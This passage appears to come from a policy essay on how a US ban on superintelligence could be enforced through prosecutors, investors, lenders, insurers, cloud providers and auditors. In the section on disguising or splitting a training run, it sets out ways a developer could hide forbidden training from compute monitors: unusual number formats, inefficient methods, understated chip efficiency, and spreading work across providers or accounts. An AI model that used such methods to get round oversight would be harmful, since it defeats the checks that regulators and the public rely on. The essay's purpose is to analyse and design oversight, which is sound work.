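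The law could instead make it harder for executives to avoid learning what a model can do. It could require particular tests before and during training and make a named executive certify the results, as British banks name a manager responsible for each area. Skipping a test would then be an offence in itself, and prosecutors could prove it without showing what the model could do. But as with the employee statements that Scher proposes, the person who signed might know nothing about a hidden project.

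### Pardons and friendly governments

A president who opposed the ban could tell prosecutors to leave AI companies alone. Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, argues for prosecuting reckless AI executives but doesn't expect the current Justice Department to do it. He looks to state prosecutors and private lawsuits instead. His examples all involve visible harm, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes crashes. A state prosecutor would have little to charge if a hidden project had hurt nobody, unless the state had passed its own ban.

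Even if one administration declined to enforce a ban, a later one could prosecute executives who broke it. Federal prosecutors generally have five years after a crime to bring charges. If an executive broke a ban in 2027, the administration that takes office in January 2029 would have about three years to prosecute, unless Congress set a different limit. An executive counting on political protection therefore has to expect either another friendly president or a pardon.

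An executive with powerful friends could realistically hope for a pardon. Changpeng Zhao, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. He served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. A president can also pardon people before prosecutors charge them, but only for what they have already done. Because the ban bill covers possession, an executive who kept a forbidden model after a pardon would be committing a new offence.

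A presidential pardon has no effect on state crimes or on shareholders' claims under Delaware law. But if the government never punished the company and the forbidden system made money, the shareholders would have trouble proving a loss.

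## Investors, lenders and insurers

Investors, lenders and insurers could penalise a developer for breaching the ban even if the government chose to ignore the breach, because a president can pardon an executive but can't make anyone buy the company's shares, lend it money or insure it. They would first have to hear about the breach, though, and most of what they know about a developer's work comes from the developer.

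### How investors can respond to a breach

An investor's simplest response to a breach is to sell its shares. This takes no money from the company, because the buyer pays the seller. A lower share price still hurts employees and executives who hold shares, and the company has to issue more shares to raise the same sum. But the price falls only if other investors agree that the company is now worth less. If one fund sells on principle while everyone else expects the breach to be profitable, the others will buy its shares at roughly the old price.

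Investors who lose money can also sue. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, a case about a superintelligence ban might go like this.

1. A developer tells investors that it complies with the ban, although its executives know that it doesn't.
2. Investors buy shares at a price that reflects this statement.
3. News of the breach comes out and the price falls.
4. People who bought between the statement and the news sue for their losses. They must prove that the statement was false and mattered to investors, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that the news caused the fall.

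The developer can avoid the first step by saying nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break this part of the rule, although a statement can still be misleading because of what it leaves out. General promises to obey the law rarely count as the first step either, because judges assume investors ignore them.

Investors could sue an AI developer that described a breach of the ban as something that might happen when it was already happening. Facebook faced such a suit because it told investors that someone might misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place. AI developers warn of many risks. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of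 risks* notes that risks take up nearly a third of the filing.

People who buy newly issued shares in a public offering have an easier claim, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue over an important falsehood in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A developer that offered shares to the public after a ban took effect would therefore have to be careful about what those documents said.

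A lie to investors could also help expose the breach. The lie would violate securities law, so an employee who reported it could claim an SEC whistleblower reward, even if the ban offered none. However, the president appoints the SEC's commissioners, and they might not want to pursue the case.

### Why markets punish fraud more than pollution

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that federal authorities pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their accounts. On average, a company lost 38% of its market value when the news came out.

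| Part of the loss | Share of the loss | Approximate share of the company's earlier value |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a price that false accounts had inflated | 24.5% | 9% |
| Expected fines and legal settlements | 8.8% | 3% |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | 25% |

"Lost reputation" means the fall in expected profits as customers, suppliers and investors demand better terms or go elsewhere. This loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million per company. Karpoff and his co-authors calculated it as what remained after subtracting the other two parts, so it may include other losses, such as the disruption of replacing senior managers. The figures also exclude companies that got away with fraud.

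Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' share prices also fell, but only by about as much as their legal penalties would explain. The sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The researchers measured how each share price moved over two days around the first press report, but they could document fines for only 148 of the cases. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In newer cases, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant loss of reputation.

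The usual explanation is that a company loses business when it harms people who trade with it. A bank that lent money based on false accounts will charge more next time, but most people who live downstream from a chemical plant were never its customers, so they have no business to take away. The fraud study fits this explanation, since companies that relied more on unwritten promises to their trading partners suffered more damage to their reputations. Volkswagen fits it too. Its software caused air pollution, but the company had also deceived its own customers, and its shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days.

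A secret superintelligence project looks more like pollution, because it would endanger the whole public while customers of the developer's lawful chatbot got the same service as before. But if the developer had promised customers that it was obeying the ban, it would have deceived them too. A hospital that trusts an AI company with patients' records might then wonder what else the company had lied about.

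If pollution is the better comparison, investors would mark down the shares of a firm that broke the ban by roughly the legal penalty they expected. If the government made clear that it wouldn't enforce the ban, the firm would avoid most of the fall in its share price as well as the legal penalty.

The likely penalty may also be hard to predict. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, could explain very little of the differences in what polluters paid. Legal penalties were not significantly related to company size. They took this as evidence that large companies aren't treated leniently, but a penalty that doesn't grow with the company hurts a large one proportionally less.

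### When a breach raises the share price

Investors who learned of a forbidden project would infer that the company might be punished and that it might be close to building something extremely valuable. In the running example, the project has a one-in-ten chance of adding $500 billion to a developer worth $1,000 billion. Suppose a discovered breach brings a 25% chance of dissolution, or 5% under a president who dislikes the ban, and dissolution leaves shareholders with nothing.

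If investors hear about the project before anyone knows whether it will work, the company is worth $1,050 billion without punishment. A 25% chance of dissolution lowers this to about $788 billion. If they hear about it after it has worked, the company is worth $1,500 billion without punishment and $1,125 billion with the same risk.

| When investors find out | Change in value if the chance of dissolution is 25% | Change in value if it is 5% |
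|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows whether the project will work | −21% | Almost none |
| After it has worked | +12.5% | +42.5% |

These figures leave out any loss of reputation. If that loss cost the developer $250 billion, about the same proportion as companies lost in the fraud study, the 12.5% rise would become a 6% fall. The figures also apply only if investors don't expect the system to hurt them.

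If a developer's share price rises on news that it broke the ban, shareholders have no loss to sue over and short-sellers can't profit from exposing the breach. Short-sellers can now bet against two more of the main developers, because SpaceX and Anthropic both listed their shares in 2026. But a short-seller who proved that a developer had secretly built superintelligence might lose money on the news.

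Investors have already shown that frightening warnings don't put them off. Anthropic told them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that they still ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. The shares rose more than 34% on their first day, valuing the company at around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

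This happened about two weeks after the Democrats won Congress and one of the ban's backers called for it to become law. The buyers may have expected a presidential veto, or thought Anthropic would do well under a ban. Buying shares in a lawful company doesn't mean they would support a crime. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement and that it will lose to rivals without it. Casar said the bill was meant to stop that process. Investors who accepted this reasoning would have a financial motive to oppose strict compliance.

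Investors may also see trouble with the government as temporary. In June 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene. He predicted that the two sides would make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. An investor who thinks this way will probably keep their shares when news of a breach of the ban comes out.

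A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose far more in an AI catastrophe than it could gain from investing in one developer, and its members would be among the victims. But the fund's votes would have little effect at a company controlled by its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, describes a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and carries no right to profits.

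Under Delaware law, a shareholder with as little as $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to weigh its public purpose against profit. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Such lawsuits have been rare, and directors could reply that building superintelligence themselves was the responsible choice.

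On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." That independence is useful if investors want the company to hurry, but it would be a disadvantage if later leaders wanted to break the ban and investors asked them to stop.

### How much new money the developers need

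Investors can deprive a company of money by refusing to buy new shares, but only if it needs to sell them. AI developers have needed enormous sums. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's offering at a record $81.3 billion and SpaceX's in June at $75 billion.

Anthropic no longer looks desperate for cash. According to thezvi, it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the first half of the year, it took in $3.9 billion more from operations than it spent on them. It received about $79.4 billion from its public offering, so it could have had around $211 billion by late November.

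The same post also quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic has committed to about $450 billion in cloud-computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so $211 billion would cover more than three years without any revenue. But the payments aren't even, and the company has other costs. Its agreements with SpaceX's AI business alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which Hindustan Times says should happen in December 2026. The blogger puts Anthropic's total computing commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion.

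Even so, a secret project lasting a year or two probably wouldn't require Anthropic to sell more shares. Investors have the most influence just before they invest. They could have insisted then on inspections or a promise to return their money after a breach, but ordinary buyers in a public offering don't negotiate terms.

The other developers differ in how much they rely on outside money. Alphabet and Meta can pay for a great deal out of advertising profits. OpenAI probably depends most on new money, since it has no comparable business and Asianet Newsable doesn't expect it to go public before 2027. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A group of large investors could slow OpenAI considerably by refusing to join its next funding round, if they knew it was breaking the ban and disapproved.

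The American bill's reported ban on funding superintelligence would give investors a reason not to fund the project if they knew about it, but also a reason to avoid finding out.

### Loans that a breach of law can end

A lender's interests are closer than a shareholder's to those of the ban's sponsors. If a developer builds a superintelligence and triples in value, its shareholders gain but its lenders earn the same interest as before. If the government dissolves the company, both could lose their money. A lender that put up $10 billion at 8.5%, roughly the return that thezvi gives for Anthropic's riskier debt, would earn $850 million a year. If a forbidden project had a 10% chance of getting the company dissolved, and the lender would then recover nothing, its expected loss would be $1 billion, more than a year's interest.

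Corporate loan agreements usually contain terms that would let it act.

1. The borrower states that it obeys the law in all important respects and promises to go on doing so.
2. It repeats the statement each time it borrows more under the agreement, and an officer regularly sends the lender a signed certificate of compliance.
3. If the borrower breaks its promise and doesn't put things right within a set time, often 30 days, it is in default.
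4. The lender can then refuse to lend more and demand immediate repayment.
5. A default on one large loan often counts as a default on the borrower's others, so several lenders can demand their money at once.

The borrower's promise to obey the law in a bank loan normally has an exception for violations that wouldn't seriously damage its business or finances. A violation that could lead to the company's dissolution should count as serious, but the borrower's lawyers could argue that it doesn't if the government doesn't intend to enforce the ban. Bonds constrain borrowers less than bank loans do, because they often contain no general promise to obey the law.

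Lenders would usually rather charge a valuable customer a fee, raise its interest rate or restrict its spending than force it into bankruptcy. These smaller measures still have an effect. The economists Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts found in 2008 that companies invested less after breaking a financial condition in a loan. But those conditions concern figures in a company's accounts, which are far easier for a lender to check than an AI model's capabilities.

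The signed certificate may be the most useful part of the arrangement. Knowingly making a false statement to a federally insured bank to influence a loan carries a maximum sentence of 30 years, ten more than the ban bill's maximum. Prosecutors also have ten years to bring the charge instead of the usual five. An executive who hid a breach from the bank in 2027 could still face trial in 2036, after at least two more presidential elections. But the law mostly doesn't cover private lending funds, which finance many data centres.

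Developers also borrow indirectly, through separate companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a company that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which is guaranteed by the chip company Broadcom. Lenders who can collect from Broadcom have less reason to care whether Anthropic obeys the law. Anthropic's cash could also have covered the whole $35 billion several times over.

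Debt can push a developer towards breaching a ban. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so slow growth could put it in default on its financing agreements. Under the American bill's pause on advanced AI, a developer would have to stop training new models but would still owe money for the computers. The threat of government punishment would deter a company less if it expected its lenders to ruin it for obeying. The bill's sponsors could reduce this problem by letting developers suspend or cancel such contracts during the pause.

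### What insurers cover and what they exclude

Directors and officers rarely work for a large company without liability insurance. It pays their legal costs and settlements when the company can't, and repays the company when it covers those costs itself or settles securities suits. In principle, an insurer can discourage crime by asking questions before it sells a policy, charging a risky company more, requiring better controls, or refusing to insure it.

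Insurance generally doesn't pay for deliberate crime. California law forbids insurers to cover losses the customer caused wilfully, and directors' policies exclude deliberate fraud and crimes. But the exclusion in directors' policies usually applies only after a final court judgment, and most shareholder suits settle first, so the insurer pays. In 2021 Delaware's Supreme Court held that state policy allows insurance for fraud, in a case about the chief executive of Dole Food. A judge had found that he cheated shareholders, but the case settled before a final judgment.

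An executive who broke a superintelligence ban could therefore expect the insurer to pay her lawyers for years, but she couldn't expect it to pay a criminal fine, and no insurance could keep her out of prison.

The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers and lawyers for their 2010 book *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*. They found that insurers do almost nothing to monitor the companies whose directors they cover. Insurers charge riskier companies more, but the difference is too small to change how a large company behaves. Managers choose the insurance and don't want to be supervised, so an insurer that insisted on inspections would lose customers to competitors.

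A rich founder may not need an insurer. In 2019, Tesla let its directors' insurance lapse because it thought the premiums were too high, and Elon Musk, who also controls xAI, agreed to cover the directors with his own money for a year. His promise did not help a director who wanted protection from Musk's own decisions and an independent opinion of their risks.

AI developers also need insurance against harm their systems cause, and this has become harder to get. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion at the time. Berkley's exclusion would bar claims connected with any actual or alleged use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions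 for generative AI.

National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares insuring AI risks with insuring cyberattacks. Ordinary policies covered cyberattacks at first because they did not exclude them. Insurers then added exclusions and began selling separate cyber insurance, and they have started to do the same with AI.

The leading developers carry little insurance for their size. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy gave a much lower figure. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated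 books. Sellers also reports that insurance for the company's directors is becoming more expensive, and that it has promised to compensate others for some losses without limit.

A developer worth $1 trillion wouldn't abandon a $50 billion project to keep a $300 million insurance policy. Insurers that exclude damage caused by AI systems from their policies are also less useful as supervisors, because they have no financial reason to find out what a developer is building.

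### Whether insurers could regulate AI

*Underwriting Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay by Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, argues for relying much more on insurers. Kvist and Dattani have a commercial interest in the idea because they run the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems. The essay argues that an insurer that has to pay for accidents wants to learn what causes them. It can then use what it learns to set safety standards, hire auditors to check whether companies meet them, and charge less to those that do. American fire insurers did something like this in the 1890s, when they supported the laboratory that still tests electrical goods for safety.

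Nuclear insurance is a closer model for catastrophes. American law has required reactor operators to carry private insurance since the 1950s, and the insurers' pool sends its own engineers to inspect reactors. Cristian Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI in 2024. Developers would be liable for certain catastrophes even if they had not been careless, and would have to buy insurance up to a limit.

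Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical about this kind of argument in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). An insurer that pays to learn how to prevent accidents can't easily stop its competitors from copying the results. It also often has a cheaper way to protect itself, such as raising the price, limiting the payout or refusing to cover the risk, as insurers' new AI exclusions do. Josephine Wolff likewise found in *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022), her history of cyber insurance, that it had done little to make companies more secure.

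Their objections are stronger for superintelligence, because an insurer pays for losses only up to the policy's limit. Suppose inspections would lower the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. On average, they would save society $10 billion but save an insurer with a $300 million policy only $3 million, so the insurer wouldn't willingly spend more than that on them.

Insurers would also have less to do under a ban than under ordinary safety rules, because they help manage lawful risks by pricing them, and nobody would openly buy a policy for a forbidden project. They could still discover such a project while inspecting lawful work. If the proposed department made insurance a condition of a developer's charter and required insurers to inspect its data centres, the developer would have to admit engineers who didn't work for it or for the president. It couldn't avoid these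 inspections by paying claims itself or by choosing a less demanding insurer.

The law would have to say what the inspectors should look for and whom they must tell. Otherwise, an insurer that found a breach might cancel the policy quietly, since it would normally owe its customer confidentiality and would gain nothing from a public scandal. The insurer would also need protection if it reported a model that a court later ruled legal.

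## Cloud providers and auditors

Cloud providers and auditors are better placed than investors or insurers to discover a secret superintelligence project. Cloud providers run data centres and auditors routinely read companies' private records, whereas an insurer needs permission to inspect a data centre. A developer that relies on cloud providers or auditors also can't simply ignore them.

### What makes a gatekeeper useful

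A gatekeeper is an outside party that can prevent a firm's wrongdoing by refusing a service or approval the firm needs. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make such parties liable for misconduct they could have disrupted by refusing. His approach suggests three conditions for relying on a gatekeeper.

1. It can detect the wrong at a reasonable cost.
2. It can stop the wrong by refusing to help, because the client has nowhere else to go.
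3. It loses more by helping than by refusing.

In theory, the auditor of a company that is about to sell shares to the public can see the accounts before the sale, spot false figures and threaten to withdraw, as Huang explains in a University of Chicago dissertation. The auditor also has a reputation to protect, because investors pay less for shares in companies whose auditor has missed fraud. Arthur Andersen had the same reasons to be careful and still approved Enron's accounts.

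*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists some reasons gatekeepers fail to prevent wrongdoing. They depend on their clients for income, and they may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing. When several gatekeepers work on one transaction, each may also leave something for the others to check. Huang adds that a strict gatekeeper can drive wrongdoers to a more lenient competitor. If only one cloud company inspected its customers closely, a developer with a secret project could use another.

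### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers need some information about their customers' work to send bills and keep the machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what providers could learn from this information, partly through interviews with six of them.

| Information | Whether the provider has it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing that the customer could have done |
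| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running a finished one |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Sometimes | Roughly how many operations the chips performed |
| Code, training data and settings | Normally not | What the customer is trying to build |

A customer who rents 20,000 chips for 30 days, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in total. That is twice the threshold in the pause proposed by the American ban bill. But the provider would charge the same for the chips whether the customer trained one model above the threshold, trained ten models well below it or answered questions from the public.

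To tell forbidden jobs from permitted ones, the provider has to look at the pattern of work. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges between machines and little traffic to the internet. In one test they cite, software told ten types of AI job apart with 95% accuracy. They warn that this is easier in a test, where researchers run most of the jobs themselves, than in a commercial data centre. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs a year, two of them forbidden, and misjudged 5%, it would raise about 50 false alarms.

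The computing patterns that providers use to recognize training also change. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems many times and rewarding the successful attempts. Most of the computing goes into producing answers, so from outside this training can look like a finished model serving customers. Heim and colleagues expected such changes and recommended that providers keep updating their methods.

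A provider that classified every job correctly still wouldn't know what the resulting model could do. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider would have to look at a customer's code or data to check details such as the training data or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Providers promise not to look except to maintain their systems or when the law compels them.

One possible solution is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area and produces a statement about the program that outsiders can trust. A developer could use this to prove, without revealing its code, that it had run a required test. But the method was unproven for large training runs when Heim and colleagues wrote about it, and it can verify only the work that the developer submits to it.

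### Disguising or splitting a training run

A developer could disguise a forbidden run by using unusual number formats or deliberately inefficient methods. Heim and colleagues suggest that the computing power this wastes might make it too expensive when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars. The expense would be much less of a deterrent for superintelligence. If a secret run cost $1 billion and disguising it doubled the cost, the extra $1 billion would be only 2% of the $50 billion gain in the running example.

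The developer could also understate how efficiently it uses its chips. Suppose it has 100,000 chips that could each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it reports that they do useful work at 34% of that speed when the true figure is 40%. The unreported 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second would reach the pause's threshold in about 19 days. Counters inside the chips can give a more exact total. But if a customer rents bare machines and installs all the software itself, the provider controls little beyond the network.

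Another method is to split the run among several providers, so that none of them sees a total above the limit. Bank customers do the same when they break a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard at the frontier. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the limit is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers with huge clusters. The American bill's lower limit makes splitting harder still, because a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 100 providers to keep each share within 10²⁵.

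This protection works only if each provider adds up everything a customer does over time, including work under other names. Otherwise, a developer could train for a while on one account, move the unfinished model to another and continue. Providers would have to share information about their customers to catch this, and competition law might restrict such sharing.

Splitting a training run has also become more practical since 2024. That year the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the pause's threshold, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a superintelligence this way.

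### Rules on identifying customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a very large model. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks come from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still require them, but it doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

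These checks would do little to enforce a ban on American developers, because they cover only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending them to domestic customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model. Amazon already knows who Anthropic is, but if a developer set up a small company to rent chips for a secret project, the extension would require the provider to find out who really owned it. Few customers need clusters this large, so providers could investigate each one thoroughly.

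A ban could go further and make providers inspect their customers. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators already make large firms include inspection rights in their contracts with other businesses, and make them pressure or punish businesses that break the rules. Cloud contracts could include the same rights. A provider that found forbidden work could slow it down, switch it off or close the account. Heim and colleagues consider closing accounts highly feasible because providers already do it for other reasons.

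### Developers that own their data centres

No outside provider can refuse service to a developer that runs its own data centres, as Google does and as Meta and xAI do for most of their work. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and its internal provider have unusually strong reasons to agree on false reports, because both gain from faster progress. They suggest that regulators inspect such data centres directly, protect whistleblowers and perhaps license anyone who operates a large cluster.

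These companies still depend on outsiders for chips and electricity. Heim and colleagues mention a registry of advanced chip sales, which a regulator could use to estimate how much computing each company could do. A chipmaker could also refuse to sell to a developer that broke the ban. But the chipmaker would know even less than a cloud provider about what the developer did with its chips, and refusing to sell wouldn't stop a project that already had enough of them.

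### Cloud companies that own shares in their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, some of it from their own shareholders. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents reported in 2025. The percentages change whenever the developers issue new shares.

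Partnerships in which cloud companies invest in AI developers can make violations of a ban easier to detect. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that these partnerships could give cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. The partnerships also required the developers to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud services. So a cloud company with a stake in a developer may know more about its work than an ordinary provider, but it has more to lose by acting on what it knows.

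How much more depends on whether the provider expects the government to enforce the ban. In the running example, a secret project is worth $50 billion to a developer worth $1,000 billion. Suppose a provider that has discovered the project earns a profit of $10 billion from the developer's contracts and owns 15% of its shares. The provider's stake would gain $7.5 billion from the project, but lose $150 billion if the government dissolved the developer.

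| Chance of dissolution | Value of helping, without shares | Value of helping, with 15% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2% | $10 billion | $14.5 billion |

The shareholding gives the provider the developer's incentives. It makes the provider more cautious when punishment is likely, but more willing to help when the government seems uninterested, which is when a ban most needs private enforcement. If computing power is scarce, the provider can rent the same chips to someone else, so the $10 billion no longer counts as a gain from helping. A provider without shares then gains nothing by helping. A provider with 15% of the shares would still gain $4.5 billion by helping if the chance of dissolution were 2%, but would lose $7.5 billion if it were 10%.

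A cloud provider that competes with its customer has different motives from one that doesn't. Anthropic rents computers from Google and from SpaceX, which owns xAI. Either might be glad to expose a rival that was about to build superintelligence first, unless it had a secret project of its own and didn't want inspectors looking at the industry.

The law could also punish the provider directly. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The order would bind anyone who knew of it and acted together with the developer, presumably including a cloud company that kept the machines running. The maximum civil penalty is $10 million a day, or about $3.7 billion a year. SpaceX expects about $37 billion a year from Anthropic, so it could pay the fine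 and keep most of the money. Wilful violations would also carry up to ten years in prison, which would be harder to treat as a business expense.

But only the Secretary could issue the order, and it would lapse after at most 45 days unless he made it final. A final order would need renewing every 90 days. Without an order, the provider would have to decide for itself that the ban covered the work, and it could be held liable for breaking its contract if a court disagreed.

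### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

Auditors can examine what cloud providers can't, including code, test results and internal messages. Their weakness is that the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in a 2013 study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

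Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants for two years. They kept about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system and changed several parts of it for the rest.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
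2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

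The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. It is still strong evidence against letting AI developers choose their own auditors, but weaker evidence that better auditors would find a secret project. The auditors in Gujarat already knew where the chimneys were and had only to report honestly what came out of them. An AI developer's auditor would first have to discover that the secret project existed.

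### Who would audit AI developers

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside review. Neither enforces a ban on superintelligence, but a ban could use the same machinery.

The yearly audit would apply to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published safety plan. The company would choose and pay the auditor, but the fee couldn't depend on the result. Neither could have a financial interest in the other. Auditors would have a right to access the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the job. The company could require them to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it.

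Developers that spend ten times as much and have revenue above $5 billion would also need an "independent verification organisation". The Department of Commerce would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or approved models that turned out to be too dangerous. Each developer would still choose and hire its own. The organisation would continuously monitor the developer, including models the developer used only internally, and would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

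The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act takes a similar approach. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, would license the verifiers and receive their reports. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to retain a verifier and give it sufficient access to their materials.

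In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These are promises rather than legal duties, so each company can presumably decide whom to admit and what to show them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the reviewer may see | Whether it would reveal a concealed project |
|---|---|---|---|
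| Yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act | The developer | Whatever is reasonably necessary to check the safety plan | Unlikely, unless the records mention it |
| Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | Unredacted records, staff and systems, including internal models | Possible if the project shares staff or computers with declared work |
| Licensed verifier in the draft that Rep. Trahan's office summarises | The developer, from a licensed list | Sufficient company materials | Possible, depending on what counts as sufficient |
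| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | Possible through daily contact with staff, but the developer could keep them away |

Embedded evaluators have an advantage over visiting auditors because they eat lunch with the researchers and may notice that a team has moved to another building and stopped discussing its work. But they could also become friendly with the staff and reluctant to accuse them, and a company that regretted its promise could end the arrangement just as the secret work began.

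The licensed verifier looks like the best of these options in theory, but it would face the same financial pressure as the auditors in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer from paying for a favourable report, but the developer could still hire a different verifier the next year. The market would have perhaps five large customers, so losing one could ruin a small firm. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to study the market's independence every year, which would at least show whether strict verifiers were losing clients.

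Randomly assigning auditors would avoid this. It would also prevent a president who disliked the ban from giving every audit to a friendly firm, as long as the government couldn't control who was on the list. But it would be hard to find enough qualified organisations with no ties to the industry, and random assignment would do little if the list had only three firms.

California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency that accepts complaints about their conduct. Registration might expose dishonest auditors, but the bill doesn't require any company to be audited or change who pays the auditor. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of frontier developers. If the developer chose and paid the auditor, these audits would have the same weakness as the old Gujarat system. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI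 developers, so it could override the Illinois measure. California's register might survive because its duties fall on auditors.

### What auditors do with their suspicions

An auditor who discovers a forbidden project can resign quietly, which protects the auditor but may leave the project running. Huang therefore distinguishes gatekeepers who must refuse to help from those who must report violations. Reporting is more useful for a superintelligence ban, because a developer could finish its work without an auditor but probably not after a report led authorities to raid its data centre.

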